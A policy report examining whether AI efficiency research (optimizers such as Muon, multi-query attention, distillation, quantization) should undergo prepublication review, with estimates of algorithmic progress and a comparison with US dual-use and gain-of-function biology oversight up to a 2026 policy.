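# Prepublication review of AI efficiency research and its precedents

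## What is efficiency research, and why would anyone review it before publication?

Efficiency research in artificial intelligence (AI) develops methods that reach a given performance with less computing power, memory, data or money. Prepublication review assesses a result's possible harms before publication and can change whether, when or how the result appears. Governments, funders and journals have applied such review to parts of biology, and physicists and cryptographers have tried versions of it. One reason to extend it to efficiency research is that a method that makes a small model cheaper to train may also improve the largest models. If so, the most capable AI systems arrive sooner, an effect called frontier acceleration in this report.

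### Training, inference and four ways to spend less

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model takes each time someone runs it. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every query.

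Training an AI model can cost millions of dollars, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cloud computing cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million or more, and cites a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to the same paper. Better chips account for part of such falls, and better methods, which efficiency research supplies, account for the rest. Four examples show the range of these methods.

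Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the parameters' memory to a quarter, though the model usually loses some accuracy.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a student of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. Developers can save compute this way only if they already have a teacher model.

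A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters while using only a small share of them for each piece.

The fourth example is the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of training data. The usual choices have been Adam and its variant AdamW, which adapt the step size for each parameter separately. A newer optimizer, Muon, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and reshapes the update so that a few directions do not dominate it. It also keeps one running record of past updates instead of Adam's two, which halves the memory the optimizer needs.

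All four help people who cannot afford a large computer, but developers also use them together in very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 3 per cent of its parameters at a time (49 billion of 1.6 trillion). DeepSeek trained it with Muon, stored the experts' parameters in a 4-bit format, and used distillation to merge several specialist models into one rather than to produce a smaller model.

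Savings at inference can also make models more capable. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more inference compute. On a text of a million tokens (words or fragments of words), DeepSeek's larger model needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as its predecessor, and a tenth of the working memory for earlier text. DeepSeek presents these savings as a way to make longer reasoning and longer tasks practical.

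### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing methods this different requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a method brings. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and it scores 60 per cent on a test. With a new method and the same training compute, it scores 65 per cent. Without the method, a score of 65 per cent would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the compute-equivalent gain is 3.

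Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a method as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help across many tasks, while a particular technique often helps on only a few. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, go further and treat the gain as a function of compute, so the same method may produce different gains in small and large training runs.

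Even for a well-studied method such as the Muon optimizer, a reviewer cannot look up an agreed efficiency gain, because the figure depends on who measures it and how. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that Muon is about twice as efficient as Adam when the developer balances model size and data for the compute available, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same prediction error. For a model of fixed size, where compute rises in step with the number of tokens, that is a gain of only 1.1 to 1.2. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW from identical starting points on two language models and two image models. Muon did better in every main comparison on equal data, but AdamW did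 better on the language models by training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the time.

### Two effects of one improvement

Pilz and colleagues relate a model's performance to investment with the equation p = f(i), where p is performance, i is the money invested in training compute, and f is the efficiency with which investment becomes performance. This efficiency improves over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same investment produces a better model. Both effects follow from the same improvement, so publishing it enables both.

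Their illustration has three actors: a company that spends heavily to push the limits of AI, a business with a moderate budget, and an individual. A certain capability appears once a model passes a given level of performance, which none of the three can reach at the start. The heavy spender reaches it after the first round of efficiency improvements, the business after the second, and the individual after the third. By then the heavy spender has moved well beyond that level and is the first to find other new capabilities.

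The illustration assumes that spending stays constant, that every actor benefits equally from each improvement, and that each has only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues later relax these assumptions. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others, and they increasingly keep their own efficiency methods private while they can still read everyone else's. Both differences favour the leader. Releasing model parameters instead favours small actors, because it gives them a capability they could never have paid to train.

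A ceiling on performance would also weaken the leader's advantage. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then further efficiency has mostly helped those who were behind. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) expects something similar for AI models in general, because each additional dollar of compute buys less improvement, so "meek" models with modest budgets approach the performance of the best. But Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that the largest efficiency gains in language models grew with compute, which implies that progress has benefited developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

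These two positions conflict less than they seem to, at least for the question of review. MIT IDE's argument is about the gap between the leader and its followers, while frontier acceleration is about when the leader reaches a given level. The leader can reach that level sooner even as the gap shrinks. The performance effect would disappear entirely only at a ceiling beyond which better performance has no practical use, and Pilz and colleagues cite work suggesting that most AI applications are still far from one.

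### From a small contest to trillion-parameter models

The concern behind prepublication review is that a method published to help small models may end up in the largest training runs. Muon, again the clearest case, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, which the AI company Prime Intellect describes as a community benchmark started by the researcher Keller Jordan. Entrants compete to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as efficiently as possible. According to the blogger varunneal, developers adopted Muon within about a year for large Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. DeepSeek has since adopted it too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a refined version and credits the reports on GLM 5 and Kimi K3 with confirming that the refinement helps. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), more than 20,000 times as many as the speedrun model.

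*Dion3* (2026), a paper on a successor to Muon, attributes Muon's success at the trillion-parameter scale to several circumstances that happened to coincide. The software of the time split the optimizer's data across machines in a way that suited Muon. The Kimi models consisted almost entirely of small experts, which kept the computation for Muon's matrix operations low, and their developer, Moonshot AI, divided the work between processors in a way that needed little extra communication. A method can do well in a small contest but add more overhead than it saves in a large run, and anyone reading the first results would have had trouble telling whether Muon would work at scale.

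The Muon case shows that a method can move from a hobby-sized model to a very large one. DeepSeek judged that its 2026 model trailed the leading ones by about three to six months on reasoning tests, and it is hard to establish from outside whether the developers of those leading models use Muon. Pilz and colleagues observed as early as 2023 that frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general models of their time, had become reluctant to share even basic facts such as a model's architecture. It is a reasonable guess that Muon advanced the frontier, but any estimate of how much depends on measured rates of algorithmic progress.

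### Why this differs from the usual dual-use worry

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause harm. In biology, where United States policy had a category of "dual-use research of concern", the typical fear is that an experiment will show how to make a virus more transmissible and a malicious reader will use the method. A reviewer can at least imagine that reader, the knowledge they lack and the damage they could do.

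Advocates of review worry that frontier acceleration will bring dangerous capabilities too soon, even if a competent engineer at a lawful company applies the method and the resulting model may have many good uses. Pilz and colleagues stress the period between a leading developer's first discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious or careless actors can reproduce it, since society has to build its defences in that time. Faster progress in efficiency shortens this period. If the most capable systems also arrive earlier, there is less time to learn how to test and control them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that algorithmic progress is one of the core difficulties in checking whether countries keep to an agreed limit on AI.

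Any harm from a single paper would be a small addition to a general speed-up in AI, to which thousands of other papers, chip designs and investments also contribute. No later accident could be traced to that paper. This makes review harder to justify than in biology, because delaying a useful method hurts identifiable people, while the benefit is small and spread across everyone. People also disagree on the more basic question of whether speeding up AI is harmful at all. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases will see its earlier arrival as a gain.

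The access effect is closer to the familiar worry about malicious users, since an efficiency method can let a small group train or run a model with dangerous abilities. A reviewer would need to judge this effect differently from the effect on frontier development, though the same paper may sometimes raise both. Quantization that fits an existing model onto a laptop mainly widens access, while an optimizer for large training runs affects frontier development more directly.

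### When a review could take place

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A claimed efficiency improvement that does not work speeds nobody up, so the possible harm grows with the quality of the research. Ordinary peer reviewers judge whether a result is correct and interesting, while prepublication reviewers would consider what follows from releasing a result that is both.

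Such a review could happen at several points. The earliest is the proposal stage, when a funder or a university department reads the plan. Changing direction is easy then, but nobody yet knows whether the method will work, let alone how it will behave in a training run thousands of times larger. A review could also happen during the project, once experiments begin to show, for instance, that the gain increases with model size. At the manuscript stage, the result is known, and the researchers can publish, wait, leave out details or show the work to selected readers. Colleagues and collaborators will usually know the main idea by then.

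The last point is the venue, the journal or conference that receives the paper. A venue has expert reviewers and an established right to reject papers, but its review tends to come late because AI researchers commonly post their papers online before a conference has accepted them. Some methods also develop outside the publication process. The speedrun that produced Muon rewards working code and fast training times, and competitors have since cut its record from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes by refining one another's ideas, including Muon. A method of this kind could already be in use by the time anyone reviews a manuscript.

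## How much does a published efficiency method speed up the largest developers?

Prepublication review would be worthwhile only if published methods significantly speed up the largest developers. Nobody has measured that effect directly, but researchers have measured how quickly training becomes more efficient overall and traced some of the gains to particular methods and developers.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

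In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model that relates performance to training compute and release date, and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. It fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year, or about 22,000 over the whole period.

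A much higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a general capability index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope of these lines is 16× per year. An average that weights the scores by the author's judgement is about 60× per year.

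These figures describe different kinds of progress. Ho and colleagues looked at pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI included later phases, which teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, for example. MIRI also measured catch-up progress, the falling cost of reaching a level that another model has already reached. A developer that is catching up can distil a stronger model or train on text generated by it. The leading developer has no stronger model to learn from, so it probably gains well under 60-fold a year from new methods.

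Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, has since reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, counting all phases of training, is about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He acknowledges that his earlier paper may be flawed because it assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Comparing models from a single developer avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, and Ho derives a rate of 2 to 5 times a year from such comparisons.

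Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year that is for the cost of running models, not training them.

Much of the measured progress may come from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 per year), and six years of better text cut it by a factor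 of 12 (1.51 per year).

This experiment is the most relevant to prepublication review, because everything in it was public. If its result held for the largest models, a review that covered only architectures and optimizers would miss most of the gain, since the better datasets came largely from published methods of filtering web pages. The result may not hold, because the largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Patel and his co-author also expect careful filtering to matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Their tests also leave out methods that help only at scale.

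### Two changes account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts and found that progress was much less even than a yearly rate suggests. They started with a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped single components for older versions to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the design that Transformers displaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will overstate what a developer gets by combining them.

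Some methods, including mixture-of-experts and better training data, were too hard to test in this way. Adding estimates for these from other papers raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the training run. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that size, the early Transformer's projected advantage over the LSTM is a factor of 352.

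The other scale-dependent change was a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to demonstrate it. The two rules give similar results for small runs, but at the 2023 scale the newer rule increases efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a further factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Compared by their logarithms, because the factors multiply, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of the total.

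The weak point is the extrapolation, which Epoch AI's Ho calls heroic because the experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the trend they measured by making the difference in trend between LSTMs and Transformers 25 per cent larger or smaller. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, although the exact multiples changed.

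If this pattern holds, most papers a reviewer sees would matter little to frontier developers, and once in many years one would matter enormously. Delaying the ordinary papers would achieve little unless the reviewer could delay a great many. Both decisive papers came from company laboratories, so a review run by universities would not have covered either.

Some of the measured progress also requires no new papers. Suppose a developer adds mixture-of-experts to its Transformers and then trains larger ones every year without changing anything else. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63 per cent a year, while its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays fixed at double. The yearly gain over LSTMs comes from applying the Transformer, a 2017 design, to ever larger runs, so withholding this year's papers would not reduce it.

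### A method that looked minor in 2019

A rare, important paper may look unremarkable when it appears. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for this pattern with nanoGPT, a simple public program for training language models. They trained models of about 50 million and about 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, with and without several published methods. For most comparisons, they counted how many steps a model using a method needed to match the unmodified model's final result.

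Three of the methods change attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens, sparse attention looks at only some of them, and FlashAttention performs the standard calculation but moves less data inside the chip. Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings record the order of the tokens. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains, where a value below 1 means the method wasted compute.

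| Method | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues class multi-query and sparse attention as compute-dependent, because both did harm in the small model and almost none in the larger one. They class the other three as compute-independent, but that label fits less well, since the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. These results show that a gain of 3.5, which would impress a reviewer, may shrink quickly as models grow, although two small models are too few to establish where either trend leads.

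When a Transformer generates text, it compares each new token with the earlier ones in several parallel "heads", and each head stores its own record of every earlier token. In a long text these records fill a large part of the chip's memory. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, a researcher at Google, proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one record. With 16 heads, this cuts the memory needed for the records to a sixteenth.

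In Shazeer's tests, translation quality hardly changed and training took almost exactly as long as before, but generating text became about 12 times faster, going from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, says the response to the paper was slow because models were then small enough that memory was not a major concern. Google later used the method in its large model PaLM, and other developers used it in Falcon and StarCoder. In 2023 researchers published a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a record, and Meta adopted it for Llama 3.

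Shazeer's paper therefore did contain the important number, but few developers yet had the problem that the saving solved. A reviewer who judged the method by its effect on training would have found no gain. One who looked at inference would have seen the twelvefold speed-up, but would have had to predict how large models would become and how much text developers would want them to handle before calling it a risk. A second test in 2019 would not have helped much with that prediction.

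### Shared progress and private advantages

Even a valuable paper adds little for a developer that already has a better method. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the gains all developers make over time from the advantages of particular developers. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed differences in the scores to training compute, release period and developer, and the remainder to the individual model.

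Shared progress over the period cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5. Differences between developers were larger. The researchers compared each main developer with a group of small ones and estimated that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, with a 41-fold difference between the efficient and inefficient ends of the range.

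The 61-fold figure is a poor guide to the frontier, so it is weak evidence that the leaders rely on private methods and have little to learn from journals. Mertens and colleagues find developers' advantages mainly in small, efficient models, and Microsoft is known for its Phi series of small models trained on synthetic text. The study's coefficients for OpenAI and Anthropic correspond to advantages of about 10-fold and 9-fold, but they are so uncertain that neither coefficient differs significantly from zero. The compute figures for many closed models are also estimates by outsiders, and the study leaves out reasoning models.

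For the best models, compute mattered far more than either kind of efficiency. Training compute grew by a factor of about 5,000 between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. That growth alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Shared progress contributed about a quarter as much as compute, and the difference between the two developers' private advantages about a tenth as much. At the frontier, shared progress therefore contributed more than private advantages, the opposite of what one would infer from the 61-fold figure.

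Neither shared progress nor private advantage corresponds to published papers. Shared progress includes methods that developers found separately or that employees carried from one company to another. A private advantage may come partly from applying public methods more skillfully. DeepSeek and Meta could read the same literature in 2024. Yet according to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on faster chips for similar or worse performance.

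Some of the gains credited to compute also depend on published methods. A developer can use 5,000 times as much compute in a training run only if it can divide the work among many thousands of chips and keep the run stable. Much of the knowledge of how to do this is public, and Patel and his co-author consider that knowledge the main achievement of research on model design in these years. A study that credits the gains from a larger run to compute alone will therefore understate what published papers contributed, and a reviewer who looks only for savings per operation would approve such papers without concern.

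### Published methods in leading open models

Developers of open models report which methods they used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining methods from the technical reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the date and origin of each. Nine are ways to spread a training run over many chips.

The time between publication and use varied widely. In April 2024 researchers at Meta published a method that trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one, and by December DeepSeek had built a version of it into V3. A 2014 technique for organising work inside a graphics chip took ten years to reach the same model. Barnett attributes 7 of the 36 methods to universities. These methods include FlashAttention, the optimizer AdamW, and byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens that both models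 use.

As with Muon, it is harder to tell how often the developers of closed models use published work. Barnett had to leave those models out, but OpenAI's GPT series is a clear example, since it is built on the Transformer, which Google published in 2017. The list contains only successes, so nobody can use it to calculate how likely developers are to adopt a new paper's method. Developers also tend to cite their own work, which probably exaggerates the share of methods from industry.

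Barnett was mainly interested in how much computing power it took to invent the methods. He estimated the number of operations in each paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware its researchers used. A limit of eight H100 chips, the number in a single server of a kind many universities own, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. The original Transformer experiments ran on hardware with less than a tenth of one H100's capacity.

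This seems to conflict with Josephson, who argues that the largest advances needed great amounts of compute to develop and validate. Both can be right if inventing a method takes much less compute than confirming its value at scale. The Transformer paper took little compute by later standards, but only later, larger runs showed how far the design's advantage would grow. Barnett notes that he counted the first paper on each method and not the follow-up work that confirmed it at scale. A university can therefore invent a method that transforms the frontier without being able to confirm that it does, while frontier developers can routinely test a published idea on hundreds of chips.

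A university paper, then, usually gives a frontier developer a candidate method to test, and its value depends on how many good candidates the developer already has. Universities may supply fewer candidates in future. Among methods whose experiments used a significant amount of compute, that amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trend in hardware continues, Barnett expects the typical new method in 2028 to come from a group with about 1,000 H100s.

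### How soon would someone else find it?

Withholding a method delays frontier developers only until one of them or another group finds it. This rediscovery time is the least studied part of the problem, and the evidence on it is indirect and mixed.

Many experiments need little compute, which suggests that rediscovery could be quick. Hundreds of groups could test an idea that needs only a single server. Dario Amodei, quoted by Josephson, has said that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of its own, frequently worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. If that is right, an ordinary university result may well duplicate something that a frontier laboratory already has or would soon find. But Amodei gave no data, and he did not say that the companies find the same improvements, which is what matters for rediscovery. An experiment that needs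 little compute may also depend on an idea that few people would have. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the final papers, not the failures that came before them.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024 without publishing the training method, yet Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to match it within months and with less training compute. But DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's product that the approach worked and roughly what the result looked like. Developers would have no such clues about an unpublished university method, so rediscovering it could take longer.

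Mertens and colleagues conclude from the lasting differences between developers that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. The record of published methods partly supports this. If a technique can be public for years before a leading developer uses it, the pace of progress depends on more than ideas. Slow adoption weakens the case for review, since publication does not bring immediate use. But it also gives a reason for review, because a method that others overlook when it is public might stay undiscovered for a long time if its inventors kept it to themselves.

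AI systems that help with research could shorten these times. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed code that would have taken very high effort. The share was about 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI takes the increase as a sign that AI is making these programmers more productive, but they work on a software product, and faster programming does not necessarily lead to more new training methods.

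The effect will probably differ between kinds of method. Patel and his co-author report a comment by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by filtering the text in many ways, training a small model on each version and keeping the best. Small improvements to a training recipe could be found the same way. Methods whose value shows only in large runs could not, because those experiments are limited by a shortage of chips rather than of people to run them. Automation would therefore make review least useful for the modest, easily tested results that make up most of the literature.

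The same tools could also increase how much a published method helps the largest developers. A laboratory that can have software read every new paper and test its method overnight will adopt useful methods sooner, including some that people would have overlooked. Whether automation makes a published method matter more or less to the frontier depends on which grows faster, a laboratory's ability to find ideas itself or its ability to screen other people's.

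### The effect of publication itself

None of these researchers measured the difference that publication makes. Estimates of yearly progress do not separate methods that developers read about from methods they invented. Experiments with single components measure how much a method helps once a developer uses it, and Barnett's list shows that developers used published methods, but neither shows when developers would have had those methods without publication. A reviewer would need that date to convert an efficiency gain into months of frontier acceleration.

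A direct study would have to compare each method's publication date with the date each frontier developer first tried it, and record whether the developer had already found an equivalent. It would also have to include published methods that developers tested and rejected. Most of this information exists only in the developers' experiment logs.

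## How does biology review dual-use research?

Reviewers of an AI method have no established figure for how many months its publication would save a frontier developer. Reviewers of risky biology also lack good data, but governments have still asked them to make decisions. The United States has rewritten its rules for these reviewers four times since 2012, most recently on 20 July 2026. The rules mainly determine which experiments receive federal money and do much less to regulate which results scientists may publish.

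### From seven experiments to one merged policy

The American rules go back to a 2004 report by a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that it said experts should discuss before anyone carried them out: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change the species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

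In 2012 the government turned this idea into a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). A project fell under the policy only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and was likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as resistance to treatment. Federal agencies had to find such projects among the research they funded. A second policy in 2014 gave universities and other research institutions part of this work.

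Gain-of-function research has separate rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, the term covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but US policy has narrowed it to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Two projects on H5N1 bird flu brought the research into public debate in 2011. In October 2014, after a series of unrelated safety incidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. One institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered.

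Funding became possible again in 2017, when the White House told departments how to review proposals that would create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Only the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, ever set up such a review.

The White House merged the two sets of rules in May 2024. Category 1 of the merged policy was DURC with a longer list, which included every agent and toxin on the government's existing register of dangerous pathogens. Category 2 covered pathogens that an experiment had made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome existing immunity, so that they might threaten public health or national security. Institutions and funding agencies were to oversee both categories, and the agency's parent department would also help oversee Category 2. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that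 the policy vastly expanded the number of agents and experiments that needed review and placed substantial new burdens on institutions.

Universities had a year to prepare for the merged policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still considered it unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. NIH had already announced in June that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research until the new policy was in place, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. The new policy came more than ten months after the order's deadline.

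### A definition by outcome

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition has two parts, and a project must meet both. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes with a biological agent:

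- more harmful effects from the agent
- a weaker immune response to it, or a less effective vaccine
- resistance to treatment or prevention, or escape from detection
- greater stability, transmissibility or ease of dissemination
- a change in the hosts or tissues it infects
- greater susceptibility of a human, animal or plant population
- the creation of an agent that had been eradicated or had died out.

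Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which means substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment.

Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these outcomes appeared in the Fink report. They also match the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word. But the government dropped the list of agents, so almost any microorganism, toxin or infectious material now qualifies if it can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment.

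Suppose a plant scientist wants to select strains of a wheat fungus that survive a common fungicide. The 2012 policy covered only research on 15 listed agents, none of them a wheat fungus, so it would not have applied to her work. Now she has to judge whether a resistant strain could seriously damage agriculture, and someone else may reach a different judgment.

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, welcomes this flexibility because no set of lists can cover everything biologists will come up with. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) relays a news report that some other supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate the question of what the government will fund.

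An older dispute suggests they have a point. In a project that NIH began funding in 2014, researchers put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a single bat coronavirus and showed that the modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment hadn't enhanced it. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules applied. Both sides knew which virus was used and how it had been modified, but they disagreed about whether the result counted as an enhancement. Many more projects depend on such judgements under the 2026 definition.

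The policy also creates a wider category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a review. It covers work that has the potential to lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences for society. Research has this potential if people with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen. An outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

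Projects therefore fall into three bands: those highly unlikely to produce the outcome get no special review, those with a non-trivial likelihood are reviewed, and those with a substantial risk are banned. The policy gives no percentages for these bands, so two experts who both put the chance at 3 per cent could still disagree about whether a project needs review. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for the definition that human experts or AI systems could apply.

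According to a footnote to the definition, reviewers should also weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against its possible harm to society. They might then accept an experiment for a vaccine programme that they would consider dangerous if it were done out of curiosity, even though the modified organism would be identical.

The government's definition of societal consequences includes information hazards among the possible harms. A reviewer may therefore object to a project because of what other people could learn from its results, even if the organism never leaves the laboratory.

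### From the investigator's statement to the funder's decision

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first decision. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must determine whether the work meets either definition and sign a statement of the conclusion, called an attestation. The investigator knows the experiment best but also has the most to gain from concluding that it meets neither definition. The institution confirms that the proposal was properly evaluated, and an official it appoints certifies that the application is accurate.

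If the work may fall into either category, the investigator consults the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge such research and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to add members of the local community. The committee and the investigator do an initial risk-benefit analysis before the proposal goes to the funder. They write a full assessment only if the agency is considering funding the project, so they do not have to write one for proposals that would fail on scientific grounds.

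The full assessment comes with a risk mitigation plan, meant to change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The plan cannot permit such research, even with precautions. It may also restrict access to the laboratory, tighten computer security or control how the researchers share information. The committee prepares both documents with the investigator, so it helps write the case it is supposed to examine, and the first outside scrutiny comes only after that.

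Some researchers doubt that anyone can do this kind of assessment well. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that data are missing, that the analysis has to assume future events, and that people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. No single body collects the scattered records of laboratory accidents. Others answer that experts in many fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data, so the gaps don't justify omitting the assessment.

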